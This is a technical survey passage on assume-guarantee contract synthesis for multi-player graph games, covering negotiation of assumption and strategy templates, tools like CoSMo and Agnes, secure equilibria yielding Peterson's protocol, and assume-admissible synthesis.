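Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues describe their method in *Assume-Guarantee Distributed Synthesis* as sound but necessarily incomplete, so it may fail to find controllers that exist. According to Anand and colleagues, the method requires safety contracts. Anand and colleagues tested its tool, Agnes, on 120 problems in which two robots share a factory floor and must each keep returning to a corner. Agnes reported that 44 of the problems had no solution, but only 2 of those were unsolvable. These figures exclude the problems on which Agnes crashed.

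Researchers in verification have other ways to handle liveness promises. Filippidis and Murray describe a method by Amir Pnueli in which each promise may depend only on promises proved at an earlier stage, so no circle of promises can arise. In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) studied rules for proving that programs work together, including circular ones. They found that several sound rules cannot prove some true statements, typically ones about liveness. They also give a circular rule that is sound and complete. But verification can break the circle by using the step-by-step behaviour of finished programs, which do not yet exist in synthesis.

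### Making the duty unconditional

Anand and colleagues allow liveness assumptions and change what each player owes instead. They replace the usual formulas with

φ_0 = Ψ_0 ∧ (Ψ_1 ⇒ Φ_0)

φ_1 = Ψ_1 ∧ (Ψ_0 ⇒ Φ_1).

These are called *contracted specifications*. Each player must now do its duty whatever the other does, and only its goal still depends on the other player. For Player 0, the change matters only if Player 1 breaks its duty:

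| Player 1's behaviour | What Player 0 owes under the usual contract | What Player 0 owes under φ_0 |
|---|---|---|
| satisfies Ψ_1 | Ψ_0 and Φ_0 | Ψ_0 and Φ_0 |
| violates Ψ_1 | nothing | Ψ_0 |

In the waiting game, φ_0 is ◇a ∧ (◇b ⇒ ◇b), which simplifies to ◇a. A strategy that waits for Player 1 now loses if Player 1 never acts. Each player must act without waiting for the other, so both reach their goals.

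To prove that this works in general, suppose Player 0 chooses a strategy that wins φ_0 from a vertex v, and Player 1 separately chooses one that wins φ_1 from v. Together, the strategies produce one play from v, which satisfies both formulas. The unconditional parts of the formulas imply that the play satisfies Ψ_0 and Ψ_1. The conditional parts then imply that it also satisfies Φ_0 and Φ_1. The proof does not use induction over time, so it works for liveness as well as safety.

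A duty may still contain a condition, as long as the player can satisfy the whole duty alone. For example, we can use Alice and Bob's original promises as duties. Alice's contracted specification then requires her to act after each of Bob's actions and, if Bob keeps the matching promise, to make him act at least once. She can no longer win by waiting forever, because if Bob never acts either, he has kept his promise but she has missed her goal. She can win by acting on every turn, which obliges Bob to respond.

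The drawback is that a player must keep doing its duty after the other has stopped. This is acceptable if the same designers build both components. Players who pursue only their own goals need a different kind of contract, which a later section describes.

### Keeping every joint solution

A contract can be sound and still leave the players little freedom, for instance by prescribing a single play. Anand and colleagues therefore also want contracts to be *maximally cooperative*, which means that they lose no play on which both players reach their goals:

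φ_0 ∧ φ_1 = Φ_0 ∧ Φ_1.

The soundness proof shows that every play on the left-hand side is also on the right. For the other direction, any play that satisfies both goals also satisfies the conditional parts of φ_0 and φ_1. It must also satisfy both duties, which it does, as shown earlier, if each duty is permissive for the other player's goal.

In the earlier game with vertices x, y and z, the contract rules out every joint solution if Player 1's duty is the assumption that GIST computes, because no play satisfies both this duty and Player 1's own goal. Player 1 also cannot win φ_1, because Player 0 can fulfil its own duty by never waiting at z.

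Permissiveness ensures that no plays are lost, but not that each player has a winning strategy. A maximally cooperative contract must therefore also let each player win its own φ_p, without help, from every vertex where a joint solution exists.

### Pairing an assumption with a strategy template

Anand and colleagues compute a *strategy template* for each player along with its assumption, which avoids having to solve a game with φ_0 as the goal to find out whether Player 0 can win it. The strategy template Π_0 has the same form as an assumption template, but it restricts Player 0's own edges. The pair (Ψ_1, Π_0) describes what Player 0 needs from Player 1 and what Player 0 will do itself.

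The pair must meet three conditions similar to those for an APA:

- It is *sufficient* if Player 0 reaches its goal from every vertex of its cooperative region whenever its strategy follows Π_0 and Player 1's follows Ψ_1.
- It is *implementable* if each player can follow its own template from every vertex, whatever the other does.
- It is *permissive* if every play that satisfies Φ_0 also satisfies Ψ_1.

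Permissiveness does not apply to Π_0, which may exclude some of Player 0's winning plays.

We can compute such a pair with small changes to the algorithms for APAs. For every kind of goal, the algorithm now also forbids Player 0's edges out of the cooperative region. For a Büchi goal, the original algorithm adds vertices from which Player 0 can force the token towards the target, but it does not record the edges Player 0 uses to do so. The new version collects these edges into live groups. For a co-Büchi goal, it marks edges of both players as co-live instead of only Player 1's. The bounds on the running time stay the same, so computing a pair for a parity goal still takes time proportional to at most n⁴.

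### When two pairs are compatible

Two pairs are *compatible* if Player 0 has a strategy that follows both its strategy template Π_0 and its duty Ψ_0, and Player 1 has a strategy that follows both Π_1 and Ψ_1.

Nayak illustrates this with the earlier game in which Player 0 wants the token to visit c infinitely often. Player 0 can move the token from a to b or straight to c. Player 1 can keep it at b or move it to d, on the way to c. The table compares two possible goals for Player 1. "Keep taking" an edge means taking it infinitely often if the token is at the edge's source infinitely often.

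| | Player 1 wants to eventually avoid b | Player 1 wants to eventually avoid d |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0's strategy template | keep taking (a, c) | keep taking (a, c) |
| Player 0's duty | take (a, b) only finitely often | none |
| Player 1's strategy template | wait at b only finitely often | take (b, d) only finitely often |
| Player 1's duty | keep taking (b, d) | keep taking (b, d) |
| Compatible? | yes | no |

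If Player 1 wants to avoid b, it can follow both of its templates by always moving the token from b to d. Player 0 can follow both of its templates by always moving from a to c, though it may also move to b a few times first. If Player 1 wants to avoid d, its strategy template and its duty place opposite requirements on the edge from b to d, as described earlier. The players then have to revise their assumptions (see the next section).

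If two pairs are compatible and meet the three conditions, each player can win its contracted specification from every vertex where a joint solution exists. Player 0 can do so with any strategy that follows both Π_0 and Ψ_0. Such a strategy does Player 0's duty on every play and, because the pair is sufficient, reaches Player 0's goal on every play where Player 1 also does its duty. Sufficiency is a condition on Player 1's strategies, but for templates it is equivalent to a condition on single plays, by the earlier fallback construction.

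There is a quick test for compatibility. For each player, we combine the two templates and check its vertices one at a time:

1. Every vertex must have an edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live.
2. Every source of a live group must have an edge in that group that is neither unsafe nor co-live.

If both conditions hold, the player can avoid all unsafe and co-live edges and take each vertex's remaining edges in turn. This satisfies every live group, including conditional ones.

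Compatible pairs of templates may still fail the test. Suppose a player's duty is to keep taking an edge that its strategy template makes co-live. The player can follow both templates if it can leave the edge's source for good, but the test checks each vertex separately, so it doesn't account for this.

### Contracts among more than two players

With k players, the contracted specification of Player p is

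φ_p = Ψ_p ∧ (Ψ_¬p ⇒ Φ_p),

where Ψ_¬p is what Player p assumes about all the others together. To compute it, we treat the others as one opponent and use the two-player algorithm. The definition of an APA carries over in the same way. Player p alone must be able to reach its goal under Ψ_¬p, and the others together must be able to guarantee Ψ_¬p. This reverses the roles in the k-player definition given earlier, where the assumption restricted a single player and all the others relied on it.

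The merged opponent does not exist, so Nayak divides the assumption among the real players according to who owns the edges. Every condition in a template concerns edges, and every edge starts at a vertex that belongs to one player. Player p's duty Ψ_p therefore consists of the parts of the other players' assumptions that concern Player p's edges. With four players, each player's duty has up to three parts, one from each of the other players' assumptions.

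The soundness proof hardly changes. If every player wins its contracted specification, the resulting play satisfies all the duties. Together, the duties imply every player's assumption about the others, so all players reach their goals.

Dividing an assumption can make it stricter, though. In the earlier game where Player 0 wants the token to keep returning to p, the edges from q to p and from r to p form one live group, so the assumption allows the token to always return from r. Suppose that q belongs to Player 1 and r to Player 2. After the division, each must keep returning the token to p from its own vertex. This excludes the play that repeats p, q, r forever, even though Player 0 wins it and the undivided assumption allows it. If the play also satisfies the other two players' objectives, the contract has lost a joint solution. Nayak proves that contracts computed in this way are sound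 for any number of players, but proves only for two players that they keep every joint solution.

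## Revising the assumptions until every player can keep them

When the templates on a player's edges contradict one another, the players have to change their assumptions. Anand and colleagues give a procedure for two players, which Nayak extends to any number. They call it negotiation, but each round only rules out behaviour that could not have been part of a joint solution, so the players do not bargain over a compromise.

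### What happens in a round

At the start of a round, each Player p considers only its own goal Φ_p. It runs the algorithm for parity goals, which gives it an assumption about the others and a strategy template for itself. The algorithm also finds two sets of vertices along the way:

- W_p is the cooperative winning region for Φ_p. A play that satisfies Φ_p never leaves it.
- C_p contains the vertices that a play can visit only finitely often if it satisfies Φ_p.

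The players then share their assumptions, and each player adds the conditions on its own edges to its strategy template. This takes almost no computation, because combining two templates only requires merging their lists of unsafe edges, co-live edges and live groups.

The procedure next runs the compatibility test from the previous section. The test checks that every vertex has a *permitted* edge, meaning one that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and that every source in a live group has a permitted edge in that group. According to Nayak, the running time is linear in the number of vertices because the test checks each vertex separately. If the templates pass, the procedure stops and returns the contracted specifications. Each player can then choose any strategy that follows its own combined template.

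If the templates fail, let W be the set of vertices that belong to every W_p, and let C be the set of vertices that belong to at least one C_p. Every player replaces its goal with

Φ_p ∧ □W ∧ ◇□¬C

and the next round begins. The new goal is still easy to handle as a parity goal. We delete all vertices outside W and give the vertices in C an odd priority higher than any other.

Anand and colleagues want to avoid a central program that knows every component's specification. In their procedure, the players exchange assumptions and sets of vertices, but not goals or strategies. These sets may still reveal a lot. In the next example, C_1 contains exactly the vertex that Player 1 wants to avoid.

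### A game that needs more than one round

In the game with vertices a, b, c and d, Player 0 wants the token to visit c infinitely often and can move it from a to either b or c. Player 1 can keep the token at b or move it to d, from which it goes on to c.

If Player 1 wants the token to eventually stay away from b, the templates are compatible, as the previous section showed, so the procedure stops after one round.

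Suppose instead that Player 1 wants the token to eventually stay away from d. The table shows the conditions on each player's edges in each round, where to "limit" an edge means to take it only finitely often.

| Round | Added to both goals | Player 0's edges | Player 1's edges | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | keep taking (a, c) | keep taking (b, d), limit (b, d) | fails at b |
| 2 | eventually avoid d | keep taking (a, c), limit (a, b) | limit (b, b), limit (b, d) | fails at b |
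| 3 | eventually avoid b and d | keep taking (a, c), limit (a, b) | limit (b, b) | passes |

In the first round, the only edge in Player 1's live group is also co-live. The players can meet either goal from all four vertices, so W contains the whole graph. C_0 is empty and C_1 is {d}, so both players add "eventually avoid d" to their goals.

The only route from b to c goes through d, so if visits to d have to stop, visits to b have to stop too. Player 0 now moves to b only finitely often and assumes that Player 1 will not keep the token waiting there. Player 1 already wanted to avoid d, so its template still allows the edge from b to d only finitely often. Both edges from b are now co-live, so b has no permitted edge.

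In the third round, both players aim to avoid b and d. Player 1 no longer needs to limit the edge to d, because it can assume that Player 0 will eventually stop sending the token to b. Player 0 may still send it there any finite number of times. Each time, Player 1 eventually moves it out of b, and in the end the token visits only a and c.

Anand and colleagues say that the conflict takes one more round to resolve, but the steps of their algorithm lead to two.

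### Why no joint solution is lost

Any play that satisfies Φ_p stays in W_p and visits C_p only finitely often. A play that satisfies all the players' goals therefore stays in W and visits C only finitely often, so it also satisfies all the new goals. Conversely, each new goal includes the old one, so any play that satisfies all the new goals satisfies all the old ones. The set of joint solutions therefore stays the same from round to round.

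The individual goals become stricter. In the example, Player 0 would accept a play that keeps passing through b and d on its way to c, but the second round excludes this play because Player 1 can't accept it.

The quick test may reject templates that a player could follow together. The procedure then needs an extra round but loses no solutions, so using the test does not make it incomplete.

For two players, the final contract therefore keeps every joint solution of the original goals. With more players, dividing the live groups may lose some joint solutions. But Nayak proves that, for any number of players, the procedure gives each player a template it can follow alone from every vertex where a joint solution exists. Any combination of strategies that follow these templates achieves all the goals. If no joint solution exists from any vertex, the procedure ends with an empty graph.

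### Why the procedure ends

Every round with a conflict either shrinks W or adds vertices to C. Suppose a round does neither. Every player can win cooperatively from all the remaining vertices, so there are no unsafe edges. All players also have the same set C_p, namely C. The co-live edges depend only on this set and the graph, so all players mark the same ones. These edges lead into C, while the edges in live groups lead outside C. Therefore no live group loses its permitted edges, and every vertex keeps at least one permitted edge, as it does in each player's own templates, so there is no conflict.

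Anand and colleagues therefore compare rounds by two numbers, the size of W and the number of vertices in W that are not in C. After each conflict, either the first number falls, or it stays the same and the second falls. On a graph with n vertices, there are therefore at most about n² rounds. Computing templates for the two parity goals in each round takes O(n⁴) time, so the total is O(n⁶). With k players, each round has k such computations, and Nayak's bound is O(kn⁶).

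These bounds look loose. W never grows and C never loses a vertex that is still in the graph, so neither of the two numbers can increase. There can therefore be only about 2n rounds, and the same argument then gives a bound of O(kn⁵).

### Tests on a factory floor

Anand and colleagues implemented the procedure in a tool called CoSMo and generated 2,357 problems in which two robots share a factory floor. The floor is a grid with randomly placed walls and one-way passages. The robots start in the lower corners, and each must visit the upper corner on the opposite side infinitely often without hitting a wall or the other robot. In a second set of goals, one robot's task depends on the other's. For example, one robot must keep visiting a place if the other keeps visiting another.

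CoSMo took much longer on parity goals than on the simpler Büchi goals, because parity templates take longer to compute and usually need several rounds. The templates for Büchi goals contain no co-live edges, so they seldom conflict.

The full results of the comparison with Agnes on 120 problems with Büchi goals are as follows:

| | CoSMo | Agnes |
|---|---|---|
| Found a solution | 118 | 60 |
| Reported that none exists | 2 (1.67%) | 44 (36.67%) |
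| Did not finish in 300 seconds | 0 | 16 (13.34%) |

Agnes was usually faster when it found a solution, but it missed about half of the solvable problems. Nayak's 2026 thesis repeats these figures and gives no newer ones.

However, Agnes and CoSMo solve different problems. Majumdar and colleagues built Agnes for components that see only their own state and some shared variables, whereas both robots in CoSMo's model can see the whole floor.

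### Adding goals one at a time

Templates are also useful when a player receives a new goal after the players have agreed on a contract. That player computes templates for only the new goal and combines them with the old ones. If the result passes the test, nobody has to recompute anything. Otherwise, the players negotiate again.

Anand and colleagues tested this on 2,244 games, made by adding random parity goals to games from the synthesis competition SYNTCOMP. They compared CoSMo with genZiel, a solver that combines all the players' goals in one central game and starts over whenever a goal is added.

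With only a few goals, genZiel was faster, because CoSMo spends time on negotiation. CoSMo's disadvantage shrank as the number of goals grew, but random goals soon contradict one another, and genZiel quickly detects that no solution is left. CoSMo was clearly faster in a second experiment, where the games had five or six permanent goals and one temporary goal at a time appeared and then disappeared. This setup is closer to a robot with standing duties and occasional errands, although random goals are a poor substitute for real ones.

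### Negotiating with safety assumptions only

The negotiation in Agnes also runs in rounds, but the components take turns. One component computes what it needs from the other, and the other must guarantee this from then on. The second component then computes what it needs from the first to reach its own goal and keep the new guarantee.

Majumdar and colleagues illustrate this with two components that must each send one packet over a shared bus within four steps. If both write at once, the bus rejects both packets. The first component assumes that the second will not transmit after the second step. The second component can accept this if the first leaves the second step free, so it assumes this in return. The first component accepts and sends its packet after the second step.

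These assumptions set fixed times, so they are safety conditions. If a component needs a liveness assumption, Agnes replaces it with a stricter safety condition. It computes live edges by the method of Chatterjee and colleagues, then requires the other component to take the live edges at each state in a fixed rotation, one per visit. The three-vertex game has only one live edge, from v0 to v1, so Player 1 would have to take it on every visit to v0 and could never wait there. If Player 1 also wants to wait at v0 infinitely often, this contract fails, even though both players could succeed if Player 1 waited one step at v0 before each move to v1.

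Agnes may also negotiate forever. Majumdar and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the general problem is undecidable.

To save time, Agnes can use simpler assumptions that rule out bad behaviour based on a short stretch of recent steps. On one of the larger bus problems, this reduced the running time from 19 seconds to 0.3 seconds. The simpler assumptions are even stricter, so Agnes starts with very short stretches and lengthens them until the negotiation succeeds or longer stretches would make no difference.

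### Certificates instead of negotiation

Finkbeiner and Passing (2021), in *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems*, avoid rounds of revision by searching for the promises and the strategies at the same time. Each component gets a strategy and a *certificate*, which describes the part of the component's behaviour that the others may rely on. The strategy must satisfy the same formula as a contracted specification, which requires it to follow the component's own certificate and to meet the component's specification if the others follow their certificates.

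In one example, two robots use the same crossing. Each must eventually cross after arriving, and they must not enter together. If the second robot's certificate requires it to always give way, the first can enter whenever it arrives. The first robot's certificate requires it not to block the crossing, so the second can get across too. The certificates don't cover what the robots do elsewhere in the factory. An engineer can therefore replace one robot's strategy without changing the other's, as long as the new strategy satisfies the same certificate.

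The search translates the problem into one logical formula with limits on the size of the strategies and certificates. It starts with small limits and raises them if there is no solution within them. In principle, this finds a solution whenever one exists, since a strategy can always serve as its own certificate. The implemented version guarantees this only if each component can observe everything that appears in its part of the specification.

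How well the search works depends on whether small certificates exist. The search took 2.7 seconds for a buffer of size 2, while a standard tool for distributed synthesis took about 50 minutes. For a seven-bit latch, the search took 106 seconds, while an older method that uses no explicit promises took 15 seconds. The older method cannot solve every problem, and Finkbeiner and Passing could report results for it on only half of their benchmarks.

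Certificates and templates suit different situations. The certificate search needs all the specifications in one place and returns a single strategy for each component, but it works directly from formulas and allows components that do not see everything. CoSMo needs a finished game graph that every player can see, but it gives each player a large set of strategies to choose from.

### Goals with degrees of success

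In the work discussed so far, a play either satisfies a goal or doesn't. Dewes and Dimitrova, in *Compositional High-Quality Synthesis*, use contracts for goals that a system can meet to varying degrees. They write the goals in LTL[F], an extension of LTL that gives each play a score between 0 and 1 and can combine scores, for example in a weighted average. The components must achieve the highest score that the inputs allow, even if that score is below 1.

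In the example, the environment controls a signal i, and two components control the signals o1 and o2. The first component gets half a point if o1 is on infinitely often, and another half if i is infinitely often followed by a step with o1 off. The second component gets one point if o2 is on infinitely often. They also share a safety rule that o2 must be off in the step after o1 is on. The total score is the lowest of the scores for the two components and the safety rule, so it can reach 1 if i is on infinitely often, but only ½ if i eventually stays off.

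Neither component can guarantee itself the best score alone. The first assumes that the second will follow the shared rule. The second assumes that o1 is off infinitely often, since otherwise the rule could force it to keep o2 off forever. The first component can guarantee that o1 is off infinitely often and still get its full score.

The method requires that no component's own goal mention another component's signals, and that the shared goal be a safety condition. The simpler factory tasks have this form, since each robot has one corner to visit and all the robots share a rule against collisions. When the assumptions are insufficient, Dewes and Dimitrova strengthen them step by step, as Agnes does. They report that their prototype outperforms a method that synthesizes all the components together.

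### Players who see only part of the state

Engineers often design a controller using a complete model, even though the finished machine will have only a few sensors. Nayak suggests doing the same with templates, where the players negotiate as if they could see everything and each then adapts its final template to what it can observe.

A player keeps track of the set of vertices where the token might be, given its own moves and observations. Any condition on an action at one of these vertices applies to the whole set. For example, if the token may be at u or u′ and turning left is unsafe at u, the player must not turn left. The player runs the usual test on these sets and, if the test passes, chooses a strategy as before.

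The test may fail even if a solution exists. For example, a player that can only turn left or right may be unable to tell vertex u from vertex u′. If turning left is unsafe at u and turning right is unsafe at u′, the player has no permitted action. It might have been able to avoid this situation, but the method does not look for a plan that does so. The number of sets can also grow exponentially with the number of vertices.

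For live groups, strategies chosen in this way do not seem to always reach all the goals, although Nayak states that they do. Suppose that turning left at u leads to the target, while turning right at u, or either way at u′, leads back to another player. That player can send the token to u or u′, and the first player cannot tell which. The first player alternates between left and right, which satisfies its condition for the set {u, u′}. But if the other player alternates too, the first player may turn right every time the token is at u. The token then never reaches the target, although both players follow their templates. Choosing between left and right at random would solve this particular problem with probability 1.

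### Working with a person who has agreed to nothing

A robot that works beside a person cannot negotiate a contract if neither knows the other's goal. Nayak therefore computes two templates for the robot's goal only. One describes what the robot should do, and the other describes what it needs from the person.

Whenever the robot has to move, it chooses at random among the actions its template allows, rather than committing to one strategy in advance. If the robot and the person get stuck in a loop, the robot will sooner or later try something else. This may be enough to align its behaviour with the person's, even though it never works out the person's goal.

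If it is not enough, the robot has to ask for help, and it is hard to decide when. An unsafe action breaks the assumption at a definite moment, so the robot warns the person whenever such an action is available. Conditions on co-live edges and live groups are never broken at a definite moment, because every finite history can still continue in a way that satisfies them. For example, a person who has ignored a helpful move a thousand times may still take it infinitely often from now on, and may never again take a co-live edge they have already taken a thousand times.

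The robot therefore records how often the person takes a co-live edge or passes up the moves in a live group. If this frequency rises above a threshold α, the robot asks for a helpful move and keeps asking until the frequency falls below α again. A lower threshold makes the robot ask earlier, perhaps about a harmless delay, and leaves the person less freedom.

The threshold is only a practical substitute for the assumption. Someone who keeps taking a co-live edge once in every thousand moves, forever, breaks the assumption, but with α = 0.01 the robot would not flag this. The robot also cannot make the person follow its advice, and it is guaranteed to succeed only if the person satisfies the assumption.

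### Blocks and soups

Nayak tried the method on a real robot arm with the three-by-three grid of blocks described earlier. The robot's task was to repeatedly reach a layout with at least four blocks, no two of them in neighbouring cells. If the person is trying to fill a diagonal, the two goals are compatible, because a diagonal and one more corner make a suitable layout. If the robot is working towards a different layout and detects no progress, its random choices can lead it to one that includes the diagonal. If the person keeps blocking every suitable layout, a display shows a request for a specific move, such as removing the block in the centre.

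The model had about 7,000 states, and computing the templates took about 6 seconds. The experiment shows that the method runs on a physical robot, but Nayak reports no success rates.

The second experiment does include measurements, and it uses *Overcooked-AI*, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare soups, which researchers often use to study cooperation. The model had about 68,000 states, and the templates took about 3 minutes to compute. A program that chose its moves partly at random stood in for the person. Each run ended when the cooks had delivered 10 soups or reached 500 moves. Nayak repeated each setting 10 times for thresholds between 0 and 0.10.

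| Robot's recipe | Person's recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 3 onions | exactly 3 onions | both recipes always satisfied, and the robot never asked for help |
| at least 2 onions | at most 2 onions | person's recipe always satisfied, robot's in more than 70% of cases even at high thresholds, and both in up to 95% at low ones |
| exactly 3 onions | exactly 2 onions | no soup satisfied both, but each recipe was satisfied about half the time at α = 0.07 |

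In the first case, the two cooks might begin with different plans for the same soup, but it was enough for the robot to adapt without asking for anything. In the second case, a soup with exactly two onions satisfies both recipes, and asking more often led the cooks to agree on it more often.

In the last case, no single soup can satisfy both cooks, but they can take turns because their goals concern what happens infinitely often. The robot got its own soup more often with a low threshold, and the person did with a high one. The even split at 0.07 came from trying several values in this kitchen, so another task would need its own threshold. Real people may also respond to repeated requests quite differently from a program.

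## Assumptions about players who pursue their own goals

The contracts in the last two sections require each player to help the others. Designers can build this help into the components of a single system, but a component from another supplier might pursue only its own goal. We can still assume that such a component will not give up its own goal to harm others.

*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) introduced a synthesis method of the same name, built on this assumption. In the paper's example, two programs, called processes, share a resource. Each has a critical section, the part of the program that uses the resource. A scheduler decides which process takes the next step, and it is *fair* if it gives both processes infinitely many turns. Each process's goal is that the two are never in their critical sections at the same time and that it eventually enters its own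 whenever it requests entry.

The synthesis tool receives two unfinished programs and must settle the choices left open in them. To ask for entry to the critical section, a process raises its own flag, sets a shared variable called "turn" to the other process's number, and waits while a certain condition holds. The tool must choose this condition from eight candidates. After leaving the critical section, a process lowers its flag and may ask again or never ask again.

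If we only require the two completed processes to meet both goals together, in one solution each process waits while "turn" is set to the other's number and makes a new request each time it finishes. Process 1 relies on Process 2 to keep making requests, because only a new request from Process 2 sets "turn" back to 1. If somebody changes Process 2 so that it makes only one request, Process 1 may wait forever.

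No solution exists if each process must instead meet its goal whatever the other does. If Process 1 ever enters its critical section, a badly written Process 2 can enter too, and if Process 1 never enters, it fails to meet its goal.

Chatterjee and Henzinger therefore look for a pair of processes that meets three conditions under every fair scheduler. Φ_1 and Φ_2 are the goals of Process 1 and Process 2, and a "version" of a process is any way of making the choices it leaves open.

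- The chosen processes together satisfy Φ_1 ∧ Φ_2.
- The chosen Process 1 satisfies Φ_2 ⇒ Φ_1 with every version of Process 2.
- The chosen Process 2 satisfies Φ_1 ⇒ Φ_2 with every version of Process 1.

The two implications allow vacuous wins. Requiring both goals to hold prevents such wins for the chosen pair of processes, but not after one of them is replaced.

### Secure equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own strategy. A *secure equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium among players who care first about reaching their own goals and second about making the others fail. With two players, Player 0 ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: only Player 0 reaches its goal, both players do, neither does, only Player 1 does.

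A secure equilibrium in which both players reach their goals is called *winning*. From such an equilibrium, Player 1 could improve its outcome only by making Player 0 fail while still reaching its own goal. Player 0's strategy prevents this if and only if all its plays satisfy Φ_1 ⇒ Φ_0. By the same argument, all plays of Player 1's strategy must satisfy Φ_0 ⇒ Φ_1. These are the conditions that Chatterjee and Henzinger place on the two processes, so we can solve their problem by finding a winning secure equilibrium.

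They model the scheduler as a third player whose goal is fairness, which it can always achieve. Their algorithm first finds the vertices from which one process can guarantee its own goal under fair scheduling and, with the scheduler's help, also make the other process fail. No winning secure equilibrium exists from these vertices, so the algorithm removes them. It then finds the vertices from which the two processes can together achieve both goals under every fair scheduler. A winning secure equilibrium exists from exactly these vertices, and finite-memory strategies are enough.

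### How Peterson's protocol results

For each process, only one of the eight candidate conditions works. Process 1 must wait while Process 2's flag is up and "turn" is 2, and Process 2 must wait while Process 1's flag is up and "turn" is 1. The result is Peterson's protocol, a standard algorithm for mutual exclusion.

Chatterjee and Henzinger rule out the other candidates one by one. For example, suppose Process 1 ignores the flag and waits while "turn" is 2. Process 2 asks first and sets "turn" to 1, and then Process 1 asks and sets "turn" to 2. Process 2 enters, leaves and never asks again. It has met its own goal, but Process 1 waits forever.

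In Peterson's protocol, Process 1 would notice that the flag of Process 2 is down and enter. Process 2 could still block it by raising its flag and then never entering, but Process 2 would then miss its own goal, which the definition assumes it will not do. (The paper's listing of the finished program has the two values of "turn" the wrong way round, which would let both processes in at once. The conditions given here are those from its case analysis.)

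### Processes with hidden variables

The 2007 method lets each process read all of the other process's variables, so the solver may return a program in which Process 1 checks a private variable of Process 2, which Process 1 could not read in a real program. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) lets the designer specify which variables each open condition may use. If each waiting condition may use only "turn" and the other process's flag, Peterson's protocol is the only solution.

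Changing one process at a time can save synthesis time. In one experiment, Process 2 received an additional task while keeping its original goal. Process 1 could stay as it was, because it works with any partner that meets that goal. Synthesizing the original pair and then extending Process 2 took 74 seconds, compared with 263 seconds to synthesize both processes with the new task from the start.

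How hard the problem is depends on the goals, on whether variables are hidden, and on whether we limit the memory that the tool may add to each process:

| Goals | Limited memory, nothing hidden | Limited memory, hidden variables | Unlimited memory, nothing hidden | Unlimited memory, hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time | undecidable |
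| GR(1) | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial time | undecidable |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

A memory limit makes GR(1) goals harder. A process that must visit two places infinitely often can easily alternate between them if it remembers which is next. Without memory, it must make the same choice every time it reaches a given vertex, and finding choices that keep taking it through both places is NP-hard.

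Because the general problem is undecidable, Bloem and colleagues first search for solutions that use little memory, then raise the limit step by step. The search eventually finds a solution if there is one, but may otherwise run forever. In one test, two processes had to swap a pair of buffers without accessing the same location at once. For buffers of size 15, the search took 877 seconds, about twice as long as finding two processes that merely worked together.

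### Assuming that others play no dominated strategy

*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) assumes that the other players use only admissible strategies, which are those that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Brenguier later used admissible strategies to find optimal assumptions.

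Each player then needs an admissible strategy that reaches its goal against all admissible strategies of the others. If all players use such strategies, each faces only admissible strategies, so every player reaches its goal.

One example is a scheduler that must grant requests for two tasks within fixed times and never run both tasks at once. The environment must request each task infinitely often, but may not repeat a request before it has been granted. The 2007 definition accepts a pair of strategies that follow one exact sequence of requests and grants. If either player departs from the sequence, the scheduler stops granting anything and the environment requests both tasks at every opportunity, so both miss their goals. These reactions make little sense if the environment is a device driver and the scheduler is part of an operating system.

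Such threats are not admissible, because they ruin the player's own goal when the player might still have reached it. The assume-admissible rule instead gives the scheduler a set of strategies, each of which can handle any order of requests that a sensible environment might produce.

Another approach, *rational synthesis*, treats one player as the system and the others as parts of its environment with their own goals. In the existential version, the designer finds a strategy for the system and an equilibrium for the other players, and assumes that they will follow that equilibrium. The universal version requires the system's strategy to work for every equilibrium the others might reach. "Equilibrium" may mean a Nash equilibrium, one that remains a Nash equilibrium after every history, or a choice of dominant strategies by all the players. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative,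 whatever the other players do.

### Combining strategies chosen separately

If different teams build the components, they should ideally be able to choose their strategies without consulting one another. Brenguier and colleagues examined which definitions allow this:

| Definition | What a player assumes about the others | Can players choose separately? |
|---|---|---|
| each player wins alone | nothing | yes |
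| the players win together | they follow the agreed strategies | no |
| assume-guarantee synthesis (2007) | they do not give up their own goals | no |
| existential rational synthesis | they follow the proposed equilibrium | no |
| universal rational synthesis | they follow some equilibrium | only with dominant strategies |
| assume-admissible synthesis | they play no dominated strategy | yes |

For rational synthesis, the question is whether the environment players can choose separately once the system's strategy is fixed.

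Strategies from two solutions to the 2007 problem may not work together because of vacuous wins. Suppose the scheduler and the environment each expect a different sequence of requests and grants. Each sees the other deviate and carries out its threat, so both goals fail. Both implications still hold, as they did when Alice and Bob waited for each other.

The definitions also differ in when a player still meets its goal after other players change their strategies. In the 2007 definition, a process still meets its goal if its partner's new strategy achieves the partner's goal when the two run together. In assume-admissible synthesis, a player still meets its goal if the others' new strategies are admissible, even if those strategies do not achieve their own players' goals.

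This robustness means that fewer games have solutions. Brenguier and colleagues prove that every two-player game with an assume-admissible solution also has a solution in the 2007 sense, but some games have only the latter. Deciding whether an assume-admissible solution exists takes polynomial time for Büchi goals and is PSPACE-complete for Muller goals.

### Punishing a harmless detour

Nayak and Schmuck (2024), in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games*, object that an equilibrium fixes one strategy for each player. They add that synthesis tools tend to favor small strategies, so they may produce strategies that punish any departure immediately.

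They illustrate this with a game that has five vertices, here called s, t0, t1, v3 and v4. Player 0 wants the token to visit t0 infinitely often, and Player 1 wants it to visit t1 infinitely often. Once the token reaches v4, it stays there forever and both players lose.

- Player 0 owns s and t0. It can move the token from s to t0 or v3, and from t0 to v3 or v4.
- Player 1 owns v3, from which it can move the token to t1, t0 or v4.
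- The only edge from t1 leads back to s.

In one secure equilibrium, the token cycles through s, t0, v3 and t1 forever. If Player 0 ever moves directly from s to v3, Player 1 responds by moving to v4, where both players lose permanently. If Player 1 ever moves from v3 to t0 instead of t1, Player 0 responds by moving from t0 to v4.

The punishment is also unnecessary. Each detour only skips the deviating player's own target once, although Nayak describes these detours as putting the other player's goal at risk. Player 1 can still visit t1 after Player 0 has skipped t0. The definition allows the punishment because both implications hold when both players lose.

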